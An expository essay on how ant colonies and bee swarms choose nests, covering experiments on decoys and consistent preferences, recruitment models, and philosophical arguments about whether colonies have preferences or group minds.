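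Scouts in a colony can assess both nests at the same time. Support for each nest builds up separately, and the colony starts moving to whichever nest reaches a quorum first. A single ant has to visit the nests in turn, so comparing them takes her longer. Sasaki and colleagues point out that a second nest could slow a colony down too if supporters of one nest inhibited recruiters to the other, as honeybee scouts do with stop signals. They found no sign of this in *T. rugatulus*.

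The slower choices of single ants also suggest that they remember the nests they have visited. Sasaki and colleagues calculated that an ant without such a memory would usually need fewer visits to choose with two nests than with one. In the earlier example of the threshold rule, she would average two visits with both nests available and 2.7 across the two kinds of single-nest trial. She should therefore have been faster overall with two nests, but the real ants were slower. Their delay in choosing the good nest is weaker evidence by itself, because the ant without memory in the example would also take longer to choose it when the poor nest was present.

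This seems to conflict with the earlier radio-tag test, in which ants showed no strong habit of returning to the better nest. But those ants were *T. albipennis* scouts in whole colonies. An ant may be able to remember and compare nests but make little use of that ability when her nestmates are also searching.

The tug-of-war model also predicts that colonies should choose faster when the nests differ more. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, colonies were not significantly faster when the nests differed in more features, although the result was close to significance. The number of features was also an imperfect measure of how easy the choice was, because pairs that differed in three features always differed in brightness, which colonies weighted heavily, while pairs that differed in only one never did.

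Workers rarely choose a nest alone in nature, but they may still be able to compare sites. Natural nest sites are often less than 30 centimetres apart, and scouts in the laboratory visit pairs of nests up to 1.2 metres apart. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks suggest that comparison might matter more when the old nest is intact and the colony has time to look for a better one. Ants that find only poor nests might then gradually lower their standards. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that when a colony has split between two nests, an ant that compared them directly could help the halves reunite.

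## Whether colonies have consistent preferences

A preference-like state ranks outcomes, so if a colony has one, its choices should fit a single ranking. One move into a dark nest is weak evidence of such a ranking, because scouts may have found the dark nest first, or the colony might have chosen the bright one if a third nest had been available. Economists have worked out the conditions under which choices fit a single ranking, and biologists have used them to test ant colonies.

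### What a single ranking requires

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) define the main conditions for consistent preferences in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*. One is transitivity, which means that if a colony prefers nest P to nest Q, and Q to R, it also prefers P to R.

*Temnothorax* colonies generally prefer dark nests with small entrances. Suppose nest P is very dark with a wide entrance, Q is dim with a medium one, and R is fairly bright with a narrow one. A colony might choose the darker nest when the difference in light is large, and otherwise the nest with the smaller entrance. This seemingly sensible rule makes the colony's choices intransitive. P and Q differ little in darkness, so the colony chooses Q for its smaller entrance, and it chooses R over Q for the same reason. But P is so much darker than R that the colony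 chooses P over R. No ranking of the three nests fits these choices, because the colony rejects each nest in favor of one of the others.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the preference between two nests stay the same when an inferior third nest is available. Its strict form, the constant-ratio rule, also requires that the ratio of colonies choosing each of the two nests stay the same. If 60 colonies out of 100 choose nest A, which is dark, and 40 choose nest B, which has a small entrance, and a third nest then attracts ten colonies, the other 90 should divide 54 to 36.

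Requiring the ratio of choices between two nests to stay the same when another nest is added is arguably too strict. Suppose colonies choose nests A and B equally often, and researchers add an exact copy of B. A might still attract half the colonies, while B and its copy each attract a quarter. The ratio of A to B would then change from 1:1 to 2:1, even though no colony's preferences about darkness or entrances had changed.

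Regularity is a weaker condition. It requires only that adding a nest never increase the share of colonies choosing a nest that was already there. Adding the copy of B does not violate this condition. Regularity would fail if, for example, B's share rose from 40% to 50% when a third nest was added.

A group can break these conditions even if all its members satisfy them. Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

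The threshold rule avoids this circle because scouts accept or reject each nest separately rather than voting on pairs. Each nest has some chance of being accepted by a scout that visits it, and nests can always be ranked by these chances. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, observed a similar process in another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, choosing food. They offered 336 workers from six colonies sugar solutions of 3.5% and 4%, and repeated the test twice. 307 workers responded the same way every time: 104 drank both solutions, 119 drank only the stronger one, and 84 drank neither. When the colonies were then offered both solutions at once, more workers drank the stronger one in all six. Only the workers that had accepted just the stronger solution made a clear difference to the result. Yamamoto and Hasegawa counted the workers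 15 minutes into the test to limit the effect of recruitment, so the colonies' ranking did not depend on it.

### Adding a decoy

A decoy is an inferior option added to a choice to see whether it changes the preference between the other options. Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt tested the effect of decoys on 26 colonies of the acorn ant *T. curvispinosus* in 2009, as Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes. Nest A was dark but had a large entrance, which is harder to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but was bright. When offered only these two, the colonies split about equally between them.

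Edwards and Pratt then added decoys, such as a nest like B but brighter. B is clearly better than this decoy because it is darker and has the same size entrance. A is also darker than the decoy but has a larger entrance, so its advantage is less clear. An animal that judges nests by comparing them might therefore come to favour B, even though neither A nor B has changed. The researchers expected the colonies to make this mistake, but the decoys had no detectable effect.

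With 26 colonies, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, such as a rise in the true share choosing B from a half to two-thirds. An even split between colonies also has two possible explanations. Half of the colonies might reliably prefer A and half B, or every colony might be indifferent and move into whichever nest gains support first. Repeated choices by the same colonies could distinguish these possibilities, but the decoy test cannot.

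Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave a similar problem to whole colonies and to isolated ants. The isolated ants switched their preference between two nests depending on their experience of an unattractive decoy, but colonies kept the same preference with or without the decoy.

The ants' error was systematic. A crowd can cancel out random errors, because some members judge a nest too favourably and others too harshly, but not an error that pushes every member in the same direction. So if the ants in a colony had all compared the nests as the isolated ants did, the colony should have shown the same bias. Pratt's explanation is that an ant in a colony typically knows only one of the nests, so she has no misleading comparison to make.

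This result rules out the idea that a colony's preference is just a lone ant's preference on a larger scale. It counts less against the summative reading, because an ant behaves differently among her nestmates. The colony's preference could still be a sum that includes her unbiased response to the one nest she has seen.

Decoys do not always mislead individual insects. Scientific American mentions honeybees among the animals that choose inconsistently when a decoy is present, but *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees* (2026) found that adding flowers without nectar did not change bees' choices between the other flowers. It also reviewed earlier research and found very little support for decoy effects in bees. The contrast between inconsistent individuals and consistent groups is well supported for house-hunting ants facing a difficult choice, but it may not hold for insects in general.

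### Time spent on a close choice

A chooser can also be inconsistent in how it spends its time. If two nests are nearly the same, picking the worse one does little harm, so a long deliberation is wasteful. People nevertheless tend to spend longer on close choices. Sasaki, Stott and Pratt (2019), in *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants*, found that individual *T. albipennis* ants also took longer to complete an emigration when the two nests were similar, whereas whole colonies decided faster.

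A race between the nests, as in the sequential choice model, could produce this result even if the colony takes no account of how much is at stake. In the earlier example, a race between a good nest and a poor one lasts 46 minutes on average. If another good nest replaces the poor one, the average falls to 41 minutes, because the colony could now choose either nest quickly. If both nests are poor, it rises to 62 minutes. In such a race, the quality of the nests determines the speed, and similarity matters only because improving the poorer nest also makes the pair more alike. To show that similarity itself speeds up a choice, researchers would need to vary it while keeping the expected time for the faster nest constant.

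### Weighing darkness against other features

Real nests differ in several ways at once, so putting them in a single ranking requires some way to weigh one feature against another. Earlier experiments suggested that acorn ants and their relatives give most weight to darkness, then to cavity height, and then to entrance width. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, Franks and colleagues found that colonies can sometimes use a weighted additive strategy, in which each feature contributes to a total score.

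A simpler strategy is to compare nests on the most important feature and consider the next one only in a tie. The two strategies can lead to different choices. Suppose darkness is worth 4 points, a high ceiling 3 and a narrow entrance 2. A colony that adds up the points would choose a bright nest with a high ceiling and a narrow entrance, which scores 5, over a dark nest with neither, which scores 4. A colony that compares darkness first would choose the dark nest.

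*Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (Chan and colleagues, 2026) included that conflict. The researchers gave ten small colonies of *T. curvispinosus*, each with 14 to 35 workers, six pairs of nests in random order. Dark nests had a wooden cover, and bright ones had a glass roof under a lamp. Cavities were 3 or 1.5 millimetres high, and entrances were 4 or 2 millimetres wide. The table shows which nest the researchers expected colonies to choose.

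| Expected choice | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, short, narrow entrance | Dark, short, wide entrance | No clear preference for the expected nest |
| Dark, tall, wide entrance | Dark, short, wide entrance | Colonies leaned towards the alternative |
| Dark, tall, wide entrance | Bright, short, wide entrance | Nearly all chose the expected nest |
| Bright, tall, wide entrance | Bright, short, narrow entrance | Every colony that moved chose the alternative |
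| Dark, short, wide entrance | Bright, tall, narrow entrance | Most chose the expected nest |
| Dark, short, narrow entrance | Bright, tall, wide entrance | Nearly all chose the expected nest |

As noted earlier, colonies chose more accurately when the nests differed in more features, with no detectable change in speed. Darkness probably explains most of this gain.

The preference for short cavities over tall ones was surprising because Pratt and Pierce (2001), in *The cavity-dwelling ant Leptothorax curvispinosus uses nest geometry*, had found that colonies of the same species, under its older name, preferred compact cavities with high ceilings to thin crevices. But Chan and colleagues gave all their nests the same volume, so the short cavities had twice the floor area of the tall ones. The tall cavities also had larger openings, because their entrances were just as wide but taller. The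 colonies may have been choosing more floor space or a smaller opening, and either preference could be consistent.

The same explanation fits the pair of bright nests. The nest that colonies chose had the larger floor and a much smaller opening, so their apparent error may only mean that the researchers misjudged which nest was better. The evidence is also weak. Only five colonies, half of those tested, moved in that test, and if each had chosen at random, all five would have agreed one time in sixteen.

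"Accuracy" here means agreement with the researchers' ranking, which differs from consistency. The six pairs also could not have shown a violation of transitivity, because that requires a closed loop of choices, such as P against Q, Q against R and R against P, and these pairs form no loop.

### Weights that change with experience

The weight a colony gives to a nest feature can change. Sasaki and Pratt offered 54 colonies of *T. rugatulus* a choice between nest E, which had a smaller entrance, and nest L, which was darker (described in Lab Online's *Ants can change their priorities while househunting*, 2013). They then forced each colony to move several times, each time choosing between two nests that differed in only one feature. That feature was always entrance size for 26 colonies and always light level for the other 28.

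Finally, the colonies chose between E and L again. After the training with entrances, 17 of the 26 colonies chose E, compared with 10 before. After the training with light, 19 of the 28 chose L, compared with 16 before. The second change is small enough to be due to chance on its own, but both changes were toward the feature that had been useful.

Some of these colonies had reversed their preference between two unchanged nests by their last choice, which is more naturally described as learning than as inconsistency. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that the conditions for a single ranking apply only while the chooser's state stays the same. For example, a person can consistently prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner and ice cream to lamb afterwards.

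The experiment did not show whether individual ants learned or only the colony did. Individual ants might have changed how they judged nests, or the training might have changed which ants were most active, so that scouts with different priorities did more of the recruiting. In *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds*, Sasaki told Howell that a logical next step would be to test individual ants outside their colonies. If isolated ants showed no change in how they judged nests, the altered weighting would be easier to attribute to the colony than to its members.

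### How recruitment can make a group inconsistent

The consistency of ant colonies may have less to do with how they evaluate nests than with how weakly ants recruit. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, argue that any group relying on strong positive feedback will seem inconsistent in some experiments. They used a model that Jean-Louis Deneubourg and co-workers had developed to describe how social insects recruit to food. In its standard form, the number of individuals $C_i$ committed to option $i$ changes at the rate

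$$\frac{dC_i}{dt} = \phi\, q_i\, \frac{(k + C_i)^{\ell}}{\sum_j (k + C_j)^{\ell}} - \nu C_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the option's quality, $\phi$ is the number of individuals making a choice per unit of time, and $\nu$ is the rate at which they abandon an option. The fraction gives the probability of choosing option $i$, which rises as more individuals commit to it. The constant $k$ makes options attractive even when nobody is there, so small crowds have little influence if $k$ is large. The exponent $\ell$ determines how steeply attraction rises with numbers. Apart from $k$, the rise is proportional when $\ell$ is 1. When $\ell$ is 2, a crowd attracts disproportionately many newcomers, much as if the newcomers were responding to a quorum.

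To see how this affects consistency, suppose one nest is 5% better than another, and $\phi/\nu = 2.2k$. Then add a third nest, identical to the poorer one. The table gives the percentage of committed individuals at each nest once the numbers settle.

| Feedback | Two nests | Three nests | Ratio of the best nest to a poorer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep ($\ell = 2$) | 79 and 21 | 43, 28.5 and 28.5 | Falls from 3.8 to 1.5 |
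| Proportional ($\ell = 1$) | 53 and 47 | 35, 32 and 32 | Falls from 1.11 to 1.09 |

With steep feedback, adding the third nest reduces a large majority to a modest lead. This breaks the constant-ratio rule badly, even though the qualities $q_i$ are unchanged and no individual has compared one nest with another. With proportional feedback, the ratio hardly changes.

The third nest has this effect because it spreads the group more thinly. Consider $n$ equally good nests (with $q_i = 1$), each with $\phi/n\nu$ supporters. A small lead for one of them never grows when $\ell$ is 1, and when $\ell$ is 2 it grows only if $\phi/\nu$ is greater than $nk$. A third nest raises that threshold from $2k$ to $3k$, so a flow of ants strong enough to settle a choice between two nests may be too weak to settle one among three.

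Nicolis and colleagues also modelled stronger flows, at which the group can settle on any of several options depending on which gains support early. At one setting, 36% of individuals chose the best option and 32% chose each of two poorer ones. At another, 96% chose the best. The group made the best choices when the flow was near the level at which more than one outcome first becomes possible. That level rises with the number of options, so a group whose flow suits a choice among four can choose badly between two.

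This could explain a difference between species. Slime moulds are single-celled organisms that spread towards food and connect it with tubes, which grow as more material flows through them. That feedback is strong, and slime moulds do change their preference between two foods when researchers add a third. *Temnothorax* ants recruit by tandem runs, at a rate roughly proportional to the number of recruiters, so Nicolis and colleagues set $\ell$ to 1 for them and predict stable preferences.

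The account of the ants is incomplete, as Nicolis and colleagues partly acknowledge. With $\ell$ at 1, the model predicts only a slight majority for the best nest, whereas real colonies usually end up entirely in one. The quorum, which is a very steep response, turns the slight majority into a unanimous choice. Weak feedback can therefore explain consistency only until ants start carrying their nestmates. Colonies also use few tandem runs when the new nest is very close, so laboratory tests may involve weaker feedback than many natural moves. Decoy tests with distant nests would show whether colonies remain consistent when they depend more on recruitment.

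Honeybee swarms might be less consistent than ant colonies. In the models with stop signals, adding a third equal site can deadlock a swarm that would have chosen between two.

Colonies may still have preferences even if weak feedback explains their consistency. Any chooser's consistency depends on some mechanism, and a person's preferences are real even though they depend on how strongly neurons excite one another. The model gives more reason to doubt that consistency is a sign of sophisticated evaluation, because the group in the model evaluates options in the same way at every setting of $\ell$ and only the recruitment changes.

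### Good reasons to choose inconsistently

Inconsistent choices can even be the best ones. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal that maximizes its rate of food intake may violate both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. In their model, an option may soon disappear or a better one may return, and the options available now can indicate what will be available later.

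The same reasoning applies to regularity. Suppose a colony has found a nest worth 6 on some scale of survival. If it keeps searching, it may find one worth 10, but otherwise it must settle for one worth 2. When the chance of finding the better nest is 60%, searching is worth 6.8 on average, so the colony should keep looking. Now suppose its scouts also find a terrible cavity, and terrible cavities are common where good ones are rare. If this lowers the chance of success to 40%, searching is worth only 5.2, and the colony should accept the nest worth 6. An option that no colony would choose has made an existing option more popular, which breaks regularity.

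The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News, in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), that such results contain "nothing anomalous or even surprising". He objects that the options are wrongly described. Accepting a nest when better ones are probably nearby is a different option from accepting it when they probably aren't, and once we distinguish the two, the choices fit a single ranking again.

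Gintis is right about the example, but if we may redescribe the options after seeing the choices, we can make any behaviour consistent, and the conditions no longer test anything. The redescription needs separate evidence, for instance that poor cavities predict a shortage of good ones and that colonies respond to such cues in other situations.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues found evidence of that kind in starlings. The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. During training, they also encountered one of two decoys, and their preference between the main options seemed to depend on which decoy it was. But one decoy provided more food over time than the other, so the birds trained with it were less hungry. When the researchers gave extra food to make up the difference, the effect of the decoy vanished. When they removed the decoys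 and varied only the extra food, the shift in preference returned. The shift apparently came from changes in the birds' hunger rather than in how they valued food.

In other cases, the decoy affects perception. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that a tiny roundworm preferred one odour to another by about two to one, but that adding a third odour reversed the preference. Only about 10% of worms went to the third odour. The researchers traced the reversal to single sensory neurons, in which one odour alters the response to another, so the inconsistency begins before any process that could count as weighing the options.

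The choices of Sasaki and Pratt's lone ants might be justified in a similar way. An ant that has visited a bad decoy nest has learned something about the nests around her, and her standards may have changed. To show that her choice was a mistake, an experiment would have to rule out that the decoy gave her useful information.

### How much consistency proves

Consistent choices show that a single ordering fits a chooser's behaviour, but a device as simple as a kitchen balance can produce such an ordering, and nobody thinks a balance has preferences. Its results are transitive. If a melon outweighs an apple and the apple outweighs a plum, the melon will outweigh the plum, and leaving a grape on the table doesn't change this.

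The decoy tests are informative mainly because colonies could have failed them. The results count against the view that a colony's response to one nest depends on which others are available. If it did, "the colony prefers A" would be a misleading way to describe a reaction to a particular set of nests. The case for a preference-like state is stronger when the same ranking guides behaviour in varied circumstances. Unlike a weighing scale, colonies sometimes pass over a nearby poor nest for a distant good one, and they give more weight to a feature that has recently been useful. Whether such flexibility is enough for a preference depends on what else a preference requires. A defender of the "intentional stance" would require less than someone who looks for a particular kind of internal state.

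Inconsistent choices are weak evidence against a preference unless the chooser's state, information and prospects stayed the same. Even then, they are evidence only against a fixed ranking of the options in question. Shoppers have preferences even though decoy products can sway their choices. Similarly, a colony might have no fixed ranking between a dark nest with a large entrance and a bright nest with a small one, yet reliably prefer either to a bright nest with a large entrance.

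## Explaining a colony's behaviour by beliefs and preferences of its own

Someone who has never heard of the waggle dance can still predict a good deal of a swarm's behaviour by supposing that the swarm wants a roomy cavity with a small entrance and knows of the cavities its scouts have visited. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the "intentional stance". On his account, if we can reliably predict what something does by treating it as a rational agent, then it is one. Whether a colony has beliefs and preferences would therefore depend on how well the method works for colonies.

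### Predicting without knowing the mechanism

Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two others, the physical stance and the design stance. Moen illustrates these with a computer in *Redundant Group Agency*. From the physical stance, we use the computer's materials and the laws of nature to predict that a key will fail because someone has spilled water on it. From the design stance, we expect the computer to do what its makers designed it to do, so pressing L will put an L on the screen. From the intentional stance, we work out what the computer ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. A person playing chess against a computer assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win, because calculating its next move from its circuits would be hopeless.

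Biologists take the design stance when they model dances and quorums. Their models can predict details that the intentional stance can't, such as how long a choice will take, but they require figures that an observer beside a real swarm rarely has, such as the rate at which scouts lose interest in each site. Predicting from the intentional stance requires only a list of the known cavities and a rough idea of what swarms prefer. Dennett thought the intentional stance was justified only if it gives predictive power that no other method does, so its value for swarms depends on how much predictive power it adds to the models.

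The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit extend the method to human groups such as companies and courts, and conclude that some groups really have minds of their own. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, finds this conclusion awkward because Dennett treats talk of beliefs as a tool for prediction, which may not reveal what exists. The method could then predict every swarm's behaviour even if a swarm's preferences were only a useful fiction. Still, if the predictions keep coming true in new situations, something about swarms must explain why, and we can ask whether it amounts to a preference.

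Roth also points out that people can have a practical reason to treat their group as an agent. Members of a political party, for example, may need to keep its policies consistent to achieve anything. No bee deliberates about whether her swarm is consistent, so the only reason to attribute preferences to a swarm is that doing so helps explain its behaviour.

### List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent

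List, who helped build the model of 200 scouts, and Pettit set out conditions for agency in a 2011 book. An agent needs states that represent how things are, motivations that specify how things should be, and the ability to act to bring things closer to what its motivations specify. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of a robot that stands fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table. The robot has to register where each object is and adjust its grip to the object's shape. It can misjudge a bottle in bad light or knock one to the floor and still be an agent, as long as it is reliable in normal conditions. A sunflower turns towards the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent because it copes only with variation in the sun's angle.

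Swarms and ant colonies meet the first condition in a limited way. The number of scouts supporting each site depends on the sites' qualities and changes when those qualities change. When Lindauer moved the sheltering brush from one hive to the other, the dances shifted to the newly sheltered hive. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, and the numbers of scouts can misrepresent the sites. One of the five Appledore swarms settled in a small box even though two of its scouts had been inside the large one.

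The second condition requires motivations that are distinct from information. Colonies of *T. albipennis* seem to have them, because how they respond to a nest depends on their needs as well as on the nest. A colony in an intact nest moves only to a better one, while a colony under harsh conditions may settle for a relatively poor nest. The third condition is the easiest to meet, since a swarm flies to its chosen cavity and ants carry one another to theirs.

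List and Pettit also expect an agent's beliefs to be consistent with one another, and much of their case for group minds depends on how hard this is for a group. Suppose three people are looking for a house for their club. They agree that a house is suitable only if it is large and dry, and they vote on one house.

| | Is it large? | Is it dry? | Is it suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
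| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but the majority holds that the house is large and dry but unsuitable. This is the "discursive dilemma". The club can avoid it by voting only on size and dryness and deriving suitability from the results, but it would then judge the house suitable even though two of its three members think it isn't. List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group can have a mind of its own.

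An insect colony avoids the dilemma because its scouts do not report on size and dryness separately. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (Feinerman and Korman, 2017) reviews evidence that an ant combines the features of a nest into a single grade. If the three club members were scouts, only the first would recruit, and their colony would form no view about size or dryness. So List and Pettit's best-known argument for group minds does not support the claim that colonies have minds. The single grade also suggests that any representation a colony has of a nest is much less detailed than a committee's can be.

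Dishonest voting is also less of a problem for colonies than for committees. Moen objects that members of a human group may vote dishonestly on a question they care little about to get their way on one that matters to them. The group can then end up with false beliefs that make sense only as a result of its members' tactics, and treating it as an agent leads to bad predictions. Scouts have much less reason to mislead one another because, as Feinerman and Korman note, workers in a colony have little genetic conflict and so usually benefit from sharing what they know.

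### Whether a colony needs a spokesperson

Pettit's 2023 paper lists five elements of group agency. The first is flexibility in pursuing goals, which the robot has and the sunflower lacks. The other four would exclude every insect colony. Members must knowingly go along with what the group requires of them, and they must authorise a voice to speak for it, as a company authorises its directors. Unless that voice is a single person's, the members must construct it, correcting their votes when those votes conflict. A group with such a voice can make commitments and keep them.

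But Pettit presents these four as requirements for human groups. People take part in a group's actions intentionally, so they need a spokesperson or an agreed procedure to give them something to go along with. Pettit argues that ants and bees play their parts more or less mechanically. He says that their colonies pursue goals as a single biological agent does, and can cope with circumstances such as changes in the available nest sites. The earlier book seems to allow for this too. According to an overview of the subject, *Group Agency*, List and Pettit accept that a group agent can sometimes form without its members having a joint intention.

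The word "mechanically" may understate what scouts can do, since an isolated ant can compare nests. But an ant can search flexibly without any idea that she is contributing to a colony's decision, and a colony would need a spokesperson only if its members had that idea. Without a spokesperson, a colony still cannot make a promise or answer for breaking it, so it is not a person in the sense that Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes, though it can still be an agent.

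Pettit's account of flexibility is a more demanding test for colonies. He imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but they are not a group agent, because nothing about how they are organised determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures that settle such questions and continue to work when its staff changes. We can find out what a colony would do in different circumstances by creating them and watching.

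### Colonies and thermostats

Critics of the intentional stance complain that it fits almost anything. If we say that a thermostat believes the room is at 18°C and wants it to be at 20°C, we correctly predict that the heating will come on. Dennett was willing to extend the stance even to plants, which "want" to blossom in spring. If colonies have preferences only in the sense that thermostats do, it is not very interesting that they have them.

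A single belief or preference attributed to a colony can account for its behaviour in many situations, whereas attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat adds nothing to the statement that the heating comes on below 20°C. The table shows what we should expect if a colony wants the best cavity it knows of, and what happened when researchers changed the sites, the colony's membership or the scouts' access to information.

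| Change | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scouts found the large box hours after a small one | The swarm takes the large box | It did |
| Researchers spoiled the large box by widening its entrance | The swarm takes a small box instead | It did |
| Researchers removed bees that had visited both of two equal boxes | The swarm still settles in one | All three swarms did |
| Doors kept each ant out of one of two nests | The colony takes the dark nest | All three colonies did when the nests were far apart, but two of three split when they were close |
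| Researchers offered five identical boxes instead of one | The choice takes no longer, since any box will do | It took more than twice as long |

The predictions hold when researchers change which sites are available and when they remove some of the best-informed members. We can also predict the choices of both bees and ants by asking which cavity is best, even though bees use dances and stop signals and ants use tandem runs and carrying. However, holding across different mechanisms does not distinguish colonies from thermostats, since some thermostats use a metal strip and others use a chip.

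A more important difference from a thermostat is that predicting a colony's choice requires knowing both how it ranks cavities and which ones its scouts have found. A swarm does not move to the best cavity if no scout has been there, and it may change its choice when a scout finds a new one. A rule such as "swarms move to large cavities" leaves out which cavities the scouts have found, the part of the explanation that resembles belief.

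A preference for good nests does not explain the failures in the table. An agent that wanted a good box would have no reason to hesitate because five were available. To explain the delay, we have to return to the design stance and ask how a quorum forms when scouts spread out over five boxes. The same is true of colonies that split between two nests. Failures like these do not rule out a preference, since people also have lapses that we can explain only by how their brains work. But the colonies fail at choices that should be easy for an agent, and all their successes concern a single kind of decision. Colonies are much more flexible than thermostats, but in these experiments their flexibility covers a much narrower range than a squirrel's.

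### Rupert's argument that group states are redundant

Even if talk of a colony's preferences predicts what it will do, the colony may not have any. Rupert argues in *Against Group Cognitive States* that a group has no mental states unless those states help to cause and explain something that its members' states do not already explain. In his example, Microsoft hires Sally. Individual employees discussed her application, voted on it, wrote the letter and arranged her pay. Once we know this, an intention belonging to Microsoft itself would explain nothing further.

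Rupert applies the argument to animals as well. If 80% of the food in an area is at one site and 20% at another, about 80% of the animals often gather at the first. A great tit on its own also visits sites in proportion to the food it has found there, so the individual behaviour of a hundred such birds would add up to the group pattern without the group having to work out how to feed itself efficiently.

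The threshold rule, under which an ant accepts any nest that seems good enough to her, is a harder test. Robinson and colleagues' simulations meet Rupert's demand for a complete explanation in terms of individuals. They include the ants' standards, their errors and how they search, but no colony preference. If real ants follow the rule, we could in principle explain every emigration in the same way.

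An explanation like that can still miss what different colonies have in common. For example, two colonies might be choosing between a good nest and a poor one. In one colony, every ant has the same standard but makes random errors in judgement, accepting the good nest on 76% of visits and the poor one on 24%. In the other, ants make no errors but have different standards, so that 24% would accept either nest, 52% only the good one, and 24% neither. If scouts search with no time limit and find both nests equally often, their numbers end up as follows.

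| Colony | Accept the good nest | Accept the poor nest | Never accept either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard, random errors | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Different standards, no errors | 64% | 12% | 24% |

With 30 scouts, the good nest would average about 23 supporters in the first colony and 19 in the second, and the poor nest about seven and four. If the quorum is ten, we should expect both colonies to move to the good nest. An ant in the first colony is a small-scale version of the whole, like one of Rupert's birds, because she too would usually end up at the good nest, in her case 76% of the time. No ant in the second colony resembles the whole in this way. "The colony prefers the good nest" is true of both colonies and predicts what both will do, while a list of the ants' standards and errors makes the similarity between the colonies hard to see.

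Rupert discusses an objection of this kind, which he credits to the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, and replies that a group-level pattern needs no psychology of its own if it is a straightforward combination of patterns in the members. He argues that psychology is independent of neuroscience because so many different physical states can underlie the same thought that only psychology has a natural way of grouping them. Dances, head butts, tandem runs and differing standards are also varied, but biologists can already group them without mental terms, by saying that support builds up faster at better sites until one reaches a quorum. Rupert's argument therefore doesn't make colony-level explanation unnecessary, but it requires anyone who calls what that explanation describes a preference to justify the term.

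Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, deny that explanations without group minds are simpler. They argue that group beliefs are new examples of a familiar kind of thing. Adding group beliefs also does not clearly increase the total number of beliefs, because a person who believes that a house has six rooms also believes that it has fewer than seven, fewer than eight and so on without end. An explanation that mentions the group can also be shorter.

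The argument about endless beliefs works poorly for ants, since an ant that accepts or rejects a nest gives no sign of having infinitely many beliefs. Sprevak and Statham argue more convincingly that a group's mental organisation is nothing beyond the organisation that the rival explanation already describes. Both accounts of an emigration include the quorum and the carrying. Calling their result a preference classifies them without adding a part to the colony, and we cannot use simplicity to judge whether the classification is correct.

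### Whether the argument would also remove individual minds

The psychologists Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis objected that Rupert's reasoning proves too much. If a complete lower-level explanation makes a higher-level one redundant, then a complete explanation in terms of neurons makes an individual's beliefs redundant. Few people would accept that nobody believes anything, so the argument must be flawed.

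Rupert replies first that we have independent evidence that people have beliefs, both from awareness of our own and from our success in predicting one another. Second, he distinguishes removing a duplicate explanation from abolishing a whole kind of explanation. If the beliefs of Microsoft's employees explain why Sally got the job, a belief held by Microsoft itself would be a second psychological explanation. An explanation by neurons is of a different kind, so it does not duplicate the psychological one.

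These replies are reasonable for people but weaker for insects. We have no access to any awareness an ant may have of her own states. We infer from a scout's behaviour that she has accepted a nest, just as we infer from a colony's behaviour that it prefers one. Successful prediction supports both inferences, so it gives us no more reason to attribute such states to the ant than to the colony.

The distinction between kinds of explanation helps Rupert only if scouts have psychological states that the colony's states would duplicate. If a scout's acceptance of a nest is only a reflex, she is comparable to a neuron, and the colony alone might have a mind. But her acceptance is probably more than a reflex, since scouts combine several features of a nest in one assessment, and isolated ants seem to remember and compare nests. Rupert's argument therefore has some force against treating a colony's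 acceptance of a nest as a psychological state of the colony, because the scouts that accepted the nest may already account for it. The argument has less force when a colony ranks two nests that no scout has ranked.

Wilson, in *Collective Intentionality in Non-Human Animals*, suspects that we need group-level mental states to explain what social insects do. For human groups, he favours a rival view, the "social manifestation thesis", which holds that only individuals have minds but some of their mental abilities appear only in groups. He finds this view less plausible for insects because he considers abilities such as a hive's decision-making "group-only", meaning that no individual insect has them. Like the philosopher Bryce Huebner, he credits hives with only a minimal kind of mind.

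That reasoning fits honeybees better than *Temnothorax* ants. A lone *Temnothorax* ant with brood to look after can choose a nest, so the ability is not unique to groups in this species. The social manifestation thesis even fits one finding well. A decoy influences the choices of isolated ants, but ants in a colony apparently judge each nest without that bias. Judging without the bias could therefore be an individual ability that appears only in company. But the thesis cannot explain a ranking of nests that no ant has, alone or in company.

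Wilson also discusses an objection by the philosopher Georg Theiner, who argued that a group mind must have other minds as its parts. Since bees have no minds, in Theiner's view, a thinking hive would be a single individual, as a brain is. Wilson answers that bees do have mental states of a limited kind, and that human groups that supposedly have minds of their own also resemble individuals. The two disagree about what to call a thinking hive, but on either view the thinking would belong to the hive.

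### A ranking that no member holds

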